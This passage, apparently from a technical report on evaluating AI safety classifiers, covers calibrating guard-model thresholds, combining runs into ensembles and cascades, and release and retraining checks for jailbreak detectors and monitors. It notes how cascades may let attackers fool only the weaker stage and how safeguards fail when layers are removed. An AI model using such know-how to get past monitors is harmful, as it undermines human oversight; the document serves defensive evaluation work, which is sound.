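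Chemistry provides direct evidence from repeated seeds. *Adsorbate-Free Screening of Dissociative Water Adsorption on Nickel Nanoparticles* (2026) trained a classifier with five seeds and applied a threshold of 0.80 to every run. AUROC averaged 0.970 with a standard deviation of 0.009, but recall averaged 0.710 with a standard deviation of 0.062. One run found 60% of the positive cases, and 98% of the cases it selected were positive. Another run found 76% of the positive cases, and 95% of its selections were positive. The first run also ranked cases slightly worse, so the two runs did not differ only in the scale of their scores.

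Thresholds can vary even more between different models. Across the six models that Talukder and Haque considered deploying, the threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold. In the worst case, running a model at another model's threshold lowered its F1 by 28 points.

The loss can be dangerous when scores fall, because a monitor that raises few alarms may appear to be working well. In one of Shire and Kim's comparisons, a language model update cut a probe's detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5% at an unchanged threshold, while its AUROC fell by only about 0.004. Resetting thresholds on stored harmless prompts required no new labels and brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target (0.98% to 1.02% for a 1% target) in all nine cases where they tried it. However, it did not always restore detection. In the case where false alarms had risen to 15%, the reset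 probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

Resetting thresholds becomes harder when several teams use one guard's scores with different thresholds. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to convert each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale based on false alarm rates. A converted score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false alarm rate, and 0.5 to 0.1%. The developer recalculates the conversion after every retraining, so the other teams can keep their thresholds. The miss rate at those thresholds can still change, so the developer has to measure it again.

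### How many harmless prompts a strict threshold needs

A threshold for a low false alarm rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a rate of 0.1% means 10 false alarms. If a fixed threshold produces that many, the exact 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that could mean about 500 to 1,800 wrong flags daily.

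Berlin gives a rule for sizing the calibration set. To estimate a false alarm rate p to within a relative error r, the developer needs about 4/(r²p) harmless prompts.

| False alarm rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| **0.1%** | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| **0.01%** | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

The developer also has to decide how sure they need to be that the false alarm rate stays within the limit. *A Few Large Shifts* uses a rule that keeps the rate within the limit on average across possible calibration sets. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 0.1%, the rule allows the threshold to flag 9 of them, but the true rate would still exceed the limit for about 46% of calibration sets.

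*VoteAlign* uses the more cautious Neyman–Pearson rule, which limits the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds the target. If the target is 0.1% and the developer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it, the threshold may flag only 4 of the 10,000 calibration prompts. The true false alarm rate then averages 0.05%, half the target, so the guard misses more harmful prompts than it needs to. A larger calibration set narrows this gap. With 64,000 prompts, the threshold may flag about 50, compared with the 64 that would match the target exactly. With fewer than 2,995 prompts, the rule can't provide a threshold for this target.

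Small calibration sets cause visible variation in false alarm rates even at looser limits. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tested a detector of hidden marks in AI output, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. Over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 examples, the measured rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. The standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points, about what chance would produce with sets of that size.

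All these calculations assume that future harmless prompts resemble those in the calibration set. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds for a guardrail on the replies of two AI models, and neither threshold flagged any of 192 harmless calibration cases. If sampling error were the only source of error, the true false-positive rates should have been below about 1.6%. On 192 new harmless cases with different request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. More calibration cases of the original kind would not have prevented this, so the developer needs to calibrate on harmless prompts from the traffic the chosen run will face.

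## Combining several runs into one decision

A developer who has trained several runs can also keep more than one, test each prompt with every run they kept, and combine the results. This ensemble is a new classifier with its own error rates, so the developer has to set its threshold and test it as they would for a single run.

### Combination rules

Averaging compares the runs' mean score with one threshold, while a majority vote uses only each run's verdict. Suppose three runs give a prompt scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, with a threshold of 0.5. The average is 0.62, so averaging flags the prompt, but a majority vote lets it through. Averaging takes account of how far each score is from the threshold. It also gives more influence to a run whose scores are more spread out, so the developer should first put the scores on a common scale, such as Berlin's scale based on false alarm rates.

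Blocking a prompt if any run flags it reduces misses but increases false alarms. Blocking only if every run flags it has the opposite effect. The ensemble can also abstain when the runs disagree and pass the prompt to a stronger model or a person.

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses an ensemble of guard models and other evaluators to judge AI systems' replies. MLCommons considered several rules for combining the evaluators' verdicts, and prioritized passing as few harmful replies as possible and getting repeatable results. It keeps the chosen rule secret so that nobody can design a system to exploit it.

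### An example with three runs

In the guard model example from the section on test noise, every run misses the same 30 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and another 60 each get past one run in five. We now add 1,000 harmless prompts to the example and assume that every run flags the same 5, while another 60 are each flagged by one run in five. We also assume that the runs err independently on the variable prompts in both sets.

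| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Referred for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One run** | 4.2% | 1.7% | none |
| **Majority of three** | 3.6% | 1.1% | none |
| **Block if any run flags** | 3.0% | 3.4% | none |
| **Block only if all flag** | 5.9% | 0.5% | none |
| **Abstain unless all agree** | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

A majority vote misses a variable prompt when at least two of the three runs miss it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so the vote misses about 6 of the 60 variable prompts, plus the 30 that every run misses. If a single flag is enough to block a prompt, a variable prompt gets through only when all three runs miss it, which has a probability of 0.008.

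The last row assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer got one referred prompt in ten wrong, the rates would be 3.3% and 0.8%. A service that receives a million harmless requests a day like those in the test would also have to review about 29,000 of them each day. If nobody can review the referred prompts, the system still has to allow or block each one. Blocking them all is the same as blocking on any flag, and allowing them all is the same as blocking only when every run flags.

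Adding runs makes a majority vote more accurate, but it can't bring the miss rate below 3.0% or the false alarm rate below 0.5%, because the vote can't correct an error that every run makes. With eleven runs, the vote would miss 3.1% of the harmful prompts and flag 0.6% of the harmless ones. Blocking a prompt if any run flags it gets worse as runs are added. With eleven runs, this rule would still miss 3.0% of the harmful prompts, but it would flag 6.0% of the harmless ones.

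Voting also makes some errors more common. If 80% of runs miss a prompt, a majority vote of three runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Voting moves each decision towards the one most runs of the recipe would make, whether or not it is correct.

A voting ensemble gives more repeatable results than a single run. In this example, retraining a single run and repeating the same test gives a miss rate with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. Retraining all the members of an ensemble reduces this to 0.24 points for a majority vote of three runs and 0.08 for a majority vote of eleven. A majority vote also still works if one run fails. If any flag is enough to block, one run that flags everything will block everything, and if every run must flag, one run that flags nothing will prevent any blocking.

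In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) states that if a system always returns one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed the share of inputs that at least one member gets right. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often all members are wrong together. On a mathematics test, all 67 language models in the study failed the same 5.2% of problems, while an estimate from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A developer should therefore count the shared errors directly. If all runs missed the same 30 of 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the share of similar prompts that they would all miss is about 2.0% to 4.3%.

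### Comparing rules at the same false alarm rate

Blocking on any flag gives a 3.0% miss rate, but a single run with a lower threshold would also miss fewer prompts and raise more false alarms. Showing that the ensemble is better than one run therefore requires comparing them at thresholds that give both the same false alarm rate.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives limits on the combined false alarm rate under an any-flag rule. The combined rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the members' rates. To guarantee a combined rate of no more than 1% with three members, a developer can set each member's threshold for a rate of 0.33%. Each member then catches less, which offsets some of the gain from combining them.

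The paper also tested this rule with safety classifiers that watch for changes in incoming data. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes and the best pair detected 48, but adding a third did not increase the total. The thresholds stayed the same as classifiers were added, so the two additional detections may have come with extra false alarms.

### Selective ensembles

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes a vote that abstains when the result is too close. The ensemble counts the runs' votes and uses a two-sided binomial test to check whether the lead could easily have arisen if the two most popular labels were equally likely. It returns the leading label if the p-value is at most a chosen limit, α, and abstains otherwise.

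For any input, the selective ensemble has at most an α chance of returning a label other than the one most runs of the recipe would give. This holds no matter how the runs split on that input, as long as the ensemble's members are independent runs. The guarantee covers agreement with the recipe's usual answer, which may be wrong. If nearly every run misses a particular jailbreak, the ensemble will probably let it through without abstaining.

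Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. They trained 200 models for each of the two image datasets and 500 for each of the other five, changing only the starting weights, and drew ensembles from these pools. The table shows how many votes were needed at α = 0.05 and how often the ensembles abstained.

| Runs | Votes needed for one label | Abstentions on six datasets | Abstentions on German Credit |
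|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.6% to 5.9% | 29.1% |
| 15 | 12 | 1.8% to 4.2% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 15 | 1.4% to 3.6% | 16.5% |

An ensemble of five runs always abstains because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A developer with five runs has to accept a weaker guarantee or train at least one more model. Models trained on German Credit, which has only 800 examples, disagreed far more than models trained on the other datasets.

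Black and colleagues compared groups of single models and found that at least one pair disagreed on each of 3.7% to 57% of the test cases, depending on the dataset. No two selective ensembles gave opposite answers on any test case. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With α at 5% and an abstention rate of 3%, two ensembles could differ on up to 16% of cases, counting those where only one abstains.

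The improvement in accuracy was much smaller. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, an ordinary vote of ten models was wrong on 15.7% of cases. Selective ensembles of ten models abstained on 4.3% of cases and were wrong on 13.7% of all cases. So for most of the errors, nearly all the models agreed on the wrong answer.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in medical images. They trained 50 copies of each model, changing only the starting weights of the last layer, and combined 2, 5 or 10 copies into a group that answered only when all its members agreed. The group's answers were usually more consistent and more often correct than a single copy's. On chest X-rays, however, the copies still agreed on some wrong diagnoses, which the unanimity rule could not catch.

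### Whether close votes are still arbitrary

One objection is that voting only hides the arbitrariness that Gomez and colleagues criticised in single classifiers. If a platform removes a post by eight votes to seven, changing one seed could have kept the post up. Suppose 55% of a recipe's runs would flag the post. Two separately trained runs would disagree about it 50% of the time, and two separately trained ensembles of 15 runs would disagree 45% of the time. An ensemble would need about 270 runs to give the recipe's usual answer 95% of the time.

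Black and colleagues acknowledge this problem with ordinary votes and use abstention to address it. A selective ensemble of ten models would abstain on nearly all such posts, so a person could decide and give a reason. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) instead proves that an ensemble's average score stabilizes as the number of models grows, and that under mild assumptions its decisions do too. The 270 runs in the example show why this helps little with the closest cases.

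The reply succeeds for the final decision, but who gets a review still depends on the seeds. If 80% of runs would flag a post, a selective ensemble of ten flags it 38% of the time and abstains 62% of the time, which sends it to a reviewer. The ensemble clears the post without review only about 4 times in a million, compared with 20% of the time for a single run. An unnecessary review does much less harm than removing a post for no reason, so selective ensembles answer most of the objection if the reviewers are competent and have enough time.

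A system can also abstain when a single model's confidence is low, which takes less computation than combining several runs. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks. Withholding the least confident decisions reduced the error rate on the rest for every model, though the benefit depended on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence is a poor substitute for multiple runs if the aim is consistency between runs, since Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did not reliably predict whether retrained models would agree.

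### Finding members that err differently

Runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share a base model, training data and method, so they also share many errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two members with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

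Each run in the three-run example misses 4.2% of harmful prompts. The misses of any two runs have a correlation of 0.76, so 3.2% of harmful prompts get past both. If one of these runs were paired with a different classifier that had the same miss rate but a correlation of only 0.3, 1.4% would get past both. With no correlation, 0.2% would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to express correlation as a number of independent votes. For k members with an average correlation of φ between their errors:

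effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The three runs in the example count as about 1.2 independent votes on harmful prompts, and adding more runs could not raise this above 1.3. Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they counted as about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's accuracy on that test was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%. On two other tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

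Weak members can also make a panel worse than its best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 language models scored 84.3%, while the best one alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer. Runs of one recipe are usually closer in quality, so they are less likely to outvote a much better member. The best member to add is about as accurate as the others and makes different mistakes.

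Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so an ensemble of the strongest available models may gain less from its variety than expected.

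Training some ensemble members with a different method can make the members' errors more varied, though individual members may be slightly less accurate. *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (2026) describes an ensemble that classifies psychological defence mechanisms in text. Its designers trained some members to write the label as text and gave others a separate classification layer. They accepted a slightly less accurate member because they expected its errors to differ more, and a later test supported the choice.

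The most relevant result for safety comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which combined different kinds of jailbreak detector. Pairing two guard models of different sizes gave a modest improvement. Pairing the larger one with a probe on the protected model's activations gave a much bigger improvement and let the fewest attacks through. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the guard models, but its ranking of the test cases was less similar to the larger guard model's ranking than the smaller guard model's was.

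Using different pretraining runs also adds variety, as the experiments on reward models and refusing models showed. A developer who can't repeat pretraining can fine-tune several public base models instead. Training each member on a different sample of the data may also help, but members trained on less data may be weaker.

Variety increases false alarms under the any-flag rule when members wrongly flag different prompts. Members can also affect one another, so testing them separately is no substitute for testing the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven kinds of safeguard, the full system refused 83% of the harmless prompts in one test, although the safeguards run separately refused only 60% between them.

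### Running fewer models on each prompt

Running three separate guard models takes about three times as much computing as running one, but a developer can often stop early. In a majority vote of three, the third run matters only if the first two disagree. In the example, they disagree on 1.9% of prompts, so the vote needs an average of 2.02 runs. If the rule blocks a prompt only when every run flags it, the system can stop as soon as one run doesn't, which happens on the first run for 98.3% of the harmless prompts. If a single flag is enough to block, stopping early saves almost no computing on harmless traffic, because the system has to complete every run before it lets a prompt through.

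A cascade saves more by using a cheap classifier on everything and a costly one only when necessary. The idea dates back at least to Viola and Jones's object detector of 2001, whose first stage quickly rejected most parts of an image. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost per harmless prompt as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that stage 1 passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the second classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the second classifier on everything. In their tests, the best cascades cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of performance.

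Some cascades performed slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. This kind of cascade flags a prompt only if both stages give it a high score, so the first stage can remove false alarms that the second would have raised. But the cascade also misses any harmful prompt that the first stage clears, so an attacker may need to fool only the weaker classifier. Cunningham and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at their cascades, so the measured performance may not hold against someone who knows how the system works.

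*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's verdict if the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, but sending too many raised the error again. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the lower cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. When the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls its second classifier, it averages that classifier's score with the probe's.

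An ensemble can also trigger a cascade. If three runs of a low-compute classifier disagree, a stronger model decides. This catches errors that depend on the seed, while a threshold on one probe's score catches prompts that are hard for that probe to classify. Neither method catches a harmful prompt that every run classifies as harmless with high confidence, so a developer should also send a random sample of cleared prompts to the stronger model.

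### Training one model to imitate an ensemble

Distillation trains a single model, the student, to reproduce an ensemble's outputs. The student costs no more to deploy than one run. It can learn from the average score instead of a yes-or-no label, so if four runs in five flag a borderline prompt, its target can be 0.8. This should reduce variation between students, because the training data specifies how to score prompts that the original labels left unclear.

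No published study appears to have tested combining repeated runs of a guard model into one decision. The closest example is *ReasoningShield* (2025), which used a panel of three language models to help label training data for a guard that checks other models' reasoning. In a pilot, the panel's labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time. A model trained on such labels can also learn the panel's shared mistakes.

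The student is also a new run with its own seed, so the ensemble's test results don't apply to it. It gives only one score, so the developer can no longer abstain when members disagree. To address this, the developer can train the student to predict that disagreement as well, or keep the ensemble for occasional audits. Weight averaging, described in the section on reward models, also produces a single model.

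### An ensemble, more data or a larger model

Instead of running three guard models on every prompt, a team could use the same computing to run one model about three times as large. It could also train on more data, which costs money to collect and label but doesn't add to the cost of each prompt. No published study appears to compare these options for guard models at equal cost, so the evidence is indirect.

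More data helps most when the training set is small. In the experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues, a guard's F1 rose about seven times as much between 500 and 2,500 examples as between 2,500 and 5,000. At 500 examples, new data will probably help more than additional runs. At 5,000, which helps more depends on whether the new examples cover prompts that the guard currently gets wrong.

Using a larger model improves results less reliably. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a model with 19.5 million weights instead of 5.3 million, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on two of their five datasets, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, neither figure changed by more than 0.7 points. *GLiGuard* describes a small guard model that competes with guards 23 to 90 times its size, so a better design can sometimes replace a lot of computing.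 Cunningham and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer of the protected model slightly outperformed a separate guard that added about 25% to the cost of running that model.

A developer can estimate how much an ensemble could help before running one. In the three-run example, an average run misses 42 prompts, but every run misses 30 of them, so even a perfect vote would catch only the other 12. If the false alarm rate has to stay the same, catching any of the 30 requires new training examples, a different base model or another kind of detector. Gomez and colleagues' toxicity classifiers probably shared most of their errors on deliberately difficult posts, so more seeds would have helped very little on those posts.

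## Making the deployment decision

A developer with several trained copies of a classifier may have to decide whether to release one of them, whether to release later copies automatically, and what to claim about the recipe. These decisions concern different sets of copies, so they need different numbers. Suppose a guard model may miss at most 5% of harmful prompts, and the developer's five runs, from the section on meta-analysis, missed 20, 26, 31, 38 and 55 prompts, each on its own set of 1,000.

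| Decision | Number it needs | Value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the run with 20 misses, named before the tests | 95% interval for that run | 1.2% to 3.1% | Release it |
| Release the same run, picked as the best of five | 95% interval on new prompts | Not yet measured | Test it again |
| Release future runs automatically | Prediction interval for a new run | 1.1% to 9.0% | Test every run first |
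| Claim that a new recipe is better | Interval for the difference between recipe averages | −1.0 to 2.4 points | Not established |
| Train a copy of a guard with a published miss rate of 2.0% | Range for another run | 0.7% to 5.6% | Test the new copy |

### Releasing a tested copy

If the developer committed to the run with 20 misses before seeing any results, that run passes because its whole interval is below 5%. The other four runs don't affect this decision, because nobody will deploy them.

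With 1,000 prompts, the upper end of the interval stays below 5% only if a run has 36 or fewer misses. The run with 38 misses has a measured miss rate of 3.8%, but its interval is 2.7% to 5.2%, so the result is inconclusive. It would pass if the developer used a one-sided 95% limit, which allows up to 38 misses. Either convention is reasonable, but the developer has to choose one before the test.

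A short test also fails many copies that meet the requirement. A copy with a true miss rate of 4% would pass the two-sided test only about 29% of the time. With 4,000 prompts, the test would allow up to 172 misses, and the same copy would pass about 84% of the time. A developer who wants a longer test after an inconclusive result should fix its size in advance, because repeating short tests until one comes out well would eventually pass a bad copy.

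If the developer picked the run with 20 misses because it was the best of five, luck probably lowered its count, and that run needs to be tested on new prompts. If harmful prompts are too scarce for a new test, the developer can instead widen the interval to account for having picked the best of five. With a 99% interval for each run, the chance that any of the five intervals is wrong is at most 5%. The upper limit for the best run is then 3.4%, which still meets the requirement. This fallback doesn't work if the developer used the same prompts to set the threshold.

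### Approving a recipe for automatic retraining

The prediction interval for a new run's miss rate reaches 9.0%, above the 5% limit, so the recipe does not qualify for release without testing. On the log-odds scale, a 5% miss rate is 0.463 above the recipe's average, or 1.17 times the standard deviation for a new run. A t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom exceeds that value about 15% of the time. If 15% of runs exceed the limit, a team that retrains four times a year has a 48% chance of producing at least one run over the limit each year.

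The 15% is uncertain. The share of runs above 5% would be less than 0.1% at one end of the 95% interval for the between-run variance and about 34% at the other.

More measurement would probably not get this recipe approved. If the estimated average and between-run variance are right, unlimited test prompts would only narrow the prediction interval to 1.1–8.8%. Twenty runs would narrow it to 1.5–6.6%, and even unlimited runs and prompts would leave it at 1.6–6.2%. The developer has to improve the recipe or lower the threshold. With five runs that vary this much, the average miss rate would have to fall from 3.2% to about 1.7% to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5%.

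Until then, the developer can keep using the recipe and test each new copy. About 60% of new copies would pass the 1,000-prompt test at the first attempt, although about 85% would meet the requirement. With 4,000 prompts, about 75% would pass. A team that retrains on a schedule should therefore expect some new copies to fail and keep the old copy in service when they do.

### Comparing recipes and using published results

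Suppose five runs of a new recipe miss 17, 22, 24, 30 and 42 of 1,000 prompts. The average miss rate is 2.7%, compared with 3.4% for the old recipe. Pooling the prompts across runs gives 135 misses in 5,000 for the new recipe and 170 in 5,000 for the old one. The 95% interval for the difference is then 0.03 to 1.37 percentage points, so the new recipe looks better.

But that calculation treats prompts as the unit of analysis, while the claim is about what the recipes produce. With runs as the unit, the variances are 1.82 and 0.92 squared percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.82/5 + 0.92/5), or 0.74 points. The interval becomes −1.0 to 2.4 points. The developer would need about 44 runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 points.

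The developer can still adopt the new recipe if it costs no more than the old one, since the best estimate is that it performs better. The developer would need stronger evidence to publish that claim or to pay much more for the new training data.

A team that trains its own copy from a published recipe has to allow for variation between runs twice, because the published run may have been unusually good and the new one may be unusually bad. If the published guard missed 20 of 1,000 prompts and its recipe varies as much as the one above, the variance on the log-odds scale is 0.124 for each of the two runs plus 0.051 for sampling error in the published test, or 0.299 in total. The 95% interval for the new copy's miss rate would then run from 0.7% to 5.6%, even if the between-run variance were known exactly.

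The same care applies when a company replaces a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". To show a rate above 99% with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 299 attempts, all of them blocked. The result would apply only to that technique and that copy of the classifier.

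### Weighing the costs

Further work is worth its cost if it could change the decision or improve what users get. Suppose the only run ready to deploy is the one with 38 misses, and its corrected miss rate is 3.7%. Suppose also that the guard receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and each miss causes $50 of harm on average. This run would miss 370 of them a month, causing $18,500 of harm.

If the developer trains one more copy, tests it on 1,000 prompts and deploys whichever copy looks better, the expected miss rate falls by about 0.6 percentage points. That prevents 60 misses a month, which is worth $3,000 a month. If the extra copy costs $2,000 to train and test, it would pay for itself in about three weeks. If it costs $1 million, that would take about 28 years.

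Whether to wait for a second run depends on what protects users in the meantime. If an old guard with a 10% miss rate is still in service, waiting two weeks would let through about 315 more harmful requests than releasing the new guard now, which is more than the second run would prevent in five months. The developer should therefore release the tested copy and train the other one afterwards. If the product is not yet public, waiting lets no harmful requests through and only delays access for legitimate users.

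| Action | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Test more prompts of the same kind | Test noise for this copy | Variation between runs, unfamiliar attacks |
| Test new kinds of attack | Uncertainty about unfamiliar attacks | Variation between runs |
| Train another run | Uncertainty about the recipe | Weaknesses that all runs share |
| Deploy an ensemble | Errors that differ between runs | Errors that all members make |
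| Lower the threshold | Misses | More false alarms |

A lower threshold can allow an earlier release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Under this approach, legitimate users bear part of the burden of uncertainty until the developer has a better classifier.

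An average harm per miss makes little sense when one miss could contribute to a catastrophe. In that case, the developer should set a separate limit for the most dangerous category and compare it with the upper end of the interval, because relying on the average gives too little weight to the chance that the deployed copy is much worse than average.

### A release checklist

Before releasing a copy, the developer should:

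1. Write down the highest acceptable miss rate and false alarm rate, the critical categories, the number of test prompts and the pass mark.
2. Record the exact weights, threshold, serving software and, for a probe, the version of the language model it reads.
3. State how many runs the team trained, including failed ones, and how it chose this one.
4. Test the chosen copy on prompts that played no part in training, selection or setting the threshold.
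5. Report the counts and intervals for both kinds of error, overall and in each critical category.
6. For a refusing model, state the number of attempts per prompt and check the judge against human labels.
7. Test the complete system as users will meet it, then test each layer with the others switched off.
8. Save the result for every prompt, so that the team can compare the next copy with this one.
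9. Name the person who can stop the release, and keep the previous version ready to use.

The tests in item 7 can give very different results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of whether OpenAI's model would help people evade DNA order screening. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. Variants with the full safeguards also refused every request, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem.

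A change in configuration is also a reason to repeat the safety tests. SecureBio reported its findings on October 30, and OpenAI sent updated versions a week later. The updated variant refused every request, even without the classifiers. All the variants shared one underlying checkpoint, so the training seed does not explain the change.

### A plan for retraining

A retrained copy should go through the same checklist, plus a few checks that compare it with the copy it replaces. For these, the developer needs a fixed regression set of prompts to run on every version. Part of the set should be a short list of attacks that every version must block. The rest should be a broad sample that includes prompts the old copy caught and prompts it missed.

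The result depends on how the developer builds the set. Copies A and B from the first section are equally good, since each missed 40 of 1,000 prompts. But B would look worse than A on a set containing only the 960 prompts A caught, because B misses 15 of them, and better on a set containing only A's 40 misses, because B catches 15 of them.

This effect can also exaggerate progress between models. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI acknowledges that low refusal rates for those models were expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. This tests whether the new defences generalise, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. The experiments on small refusing models showed that many jailbreaks that work on one model are less reliable on another, so a new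 model can do somewhat better on old jailbreaks without being more robust in general.

The developer should also count how many decisions changed in each direction. Suppose a new copy misses 24 prompts that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. If the copies were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of about √34, or 5.8. The actual difference is 14, so the new copy is probably worse on prompts like these. If new seeds usually change 3% of all decisions but this retraining changes 12%, something other than the seed has probably changed, such as the labels or the training software.

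The developer can count how often the new copy of the classifier and the old one disagree on live traffic without labeling any requests. The new copy runs alongside the old one without blocking anything, and people then read a sample of the requests on which the two disagree. Live traffic may also include kinds of request that the fixed test set lacks.

After that, the new copy can start making decisions for a small share of users. On a service with a million requests a day, a 1% rollout covers 10,000. If the false alarm rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, wrong flags will rise from about 100 to 200 a day, which the team can notice on the first day. A higher miss rate is much harder to notice. If the service gets 10,000 harmful requests a month, the new copy would receive about 100 of them and miss 3 at a 3% miss rate or 6 at a 6% rate, and someone would still have to find those misses. A gradual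 rollout is therefore a good check for false alarms and software faults, but the developer has to measure the miss rate before the rollout begins.

OpenAI also deployed models in stages inside the company. It added alignment evaluations that Astra models had to pass before internal use, then restricted their deployment for a period before allowing wider access to them as coding agents. Its monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task.

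The team should write down the number or event that would trigger a return to the old copy before the rollout begins. Examples are a flag rate more than 50% above the old copy's on the same traffic, or a confirmed miss on the list of attacks that no version may let through. Going back also means restoring the old threshold and, for a probe, possibly the old language model.

However, restoring the old copy would reopen a gap if the developer replaced it because attackers had found a way past it. In that case, the team can run both copies and block any request that either one flags, accepting more false alarms until a better copy is ready.

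### What companies report

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. In conversations where an attacker can try repeatedly, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI also describes a lower score on hateful images as not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model did not get worse, because a small test can miss a real decline. A confidence interval for the change would show how large a decline the test could have missed.

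Such intervals don't account for other kinds of error. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. It also corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

There is evidence that the models released in November 2026 were tested repeatedly. SecureBio ran each variant of GPT-6.2 Astra through its virology test at least ten times, and the four variants scored between about 59% and 62%.

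Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a small trial from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In that trial, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a biology task in 16 hours without the model (exact 95% interval 54% to 96%). Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but objects that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed it. Neither SecureBio's results nor this trial included repeated training runs of the same recipe, so they can't be used to estimate variation between runs.

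Outsiders often can't even repeat the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the card's strongest benchmark results depended on internal testing systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public, and it found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Simula also criticised Anthropic for reporting some declines in safety, including weaker resistance to prompt injection, under a reassuring headline.

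Company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by whether they help assess "High" or "Critical" capability. The capability level determines which safeguards the model needs, but the developer still has to decide what miss rate to accept from those safeguards and how certain the estimate of that rate must be.

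Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers evaluations of the company's internal monitors and a review before internal deployment. It also argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. This argument generalizes from some training runs to others, so its strength depends on how much runs vary. The earlier models also had different recipes, so they are weaker evidence than repeated runs of the same recipe would be.

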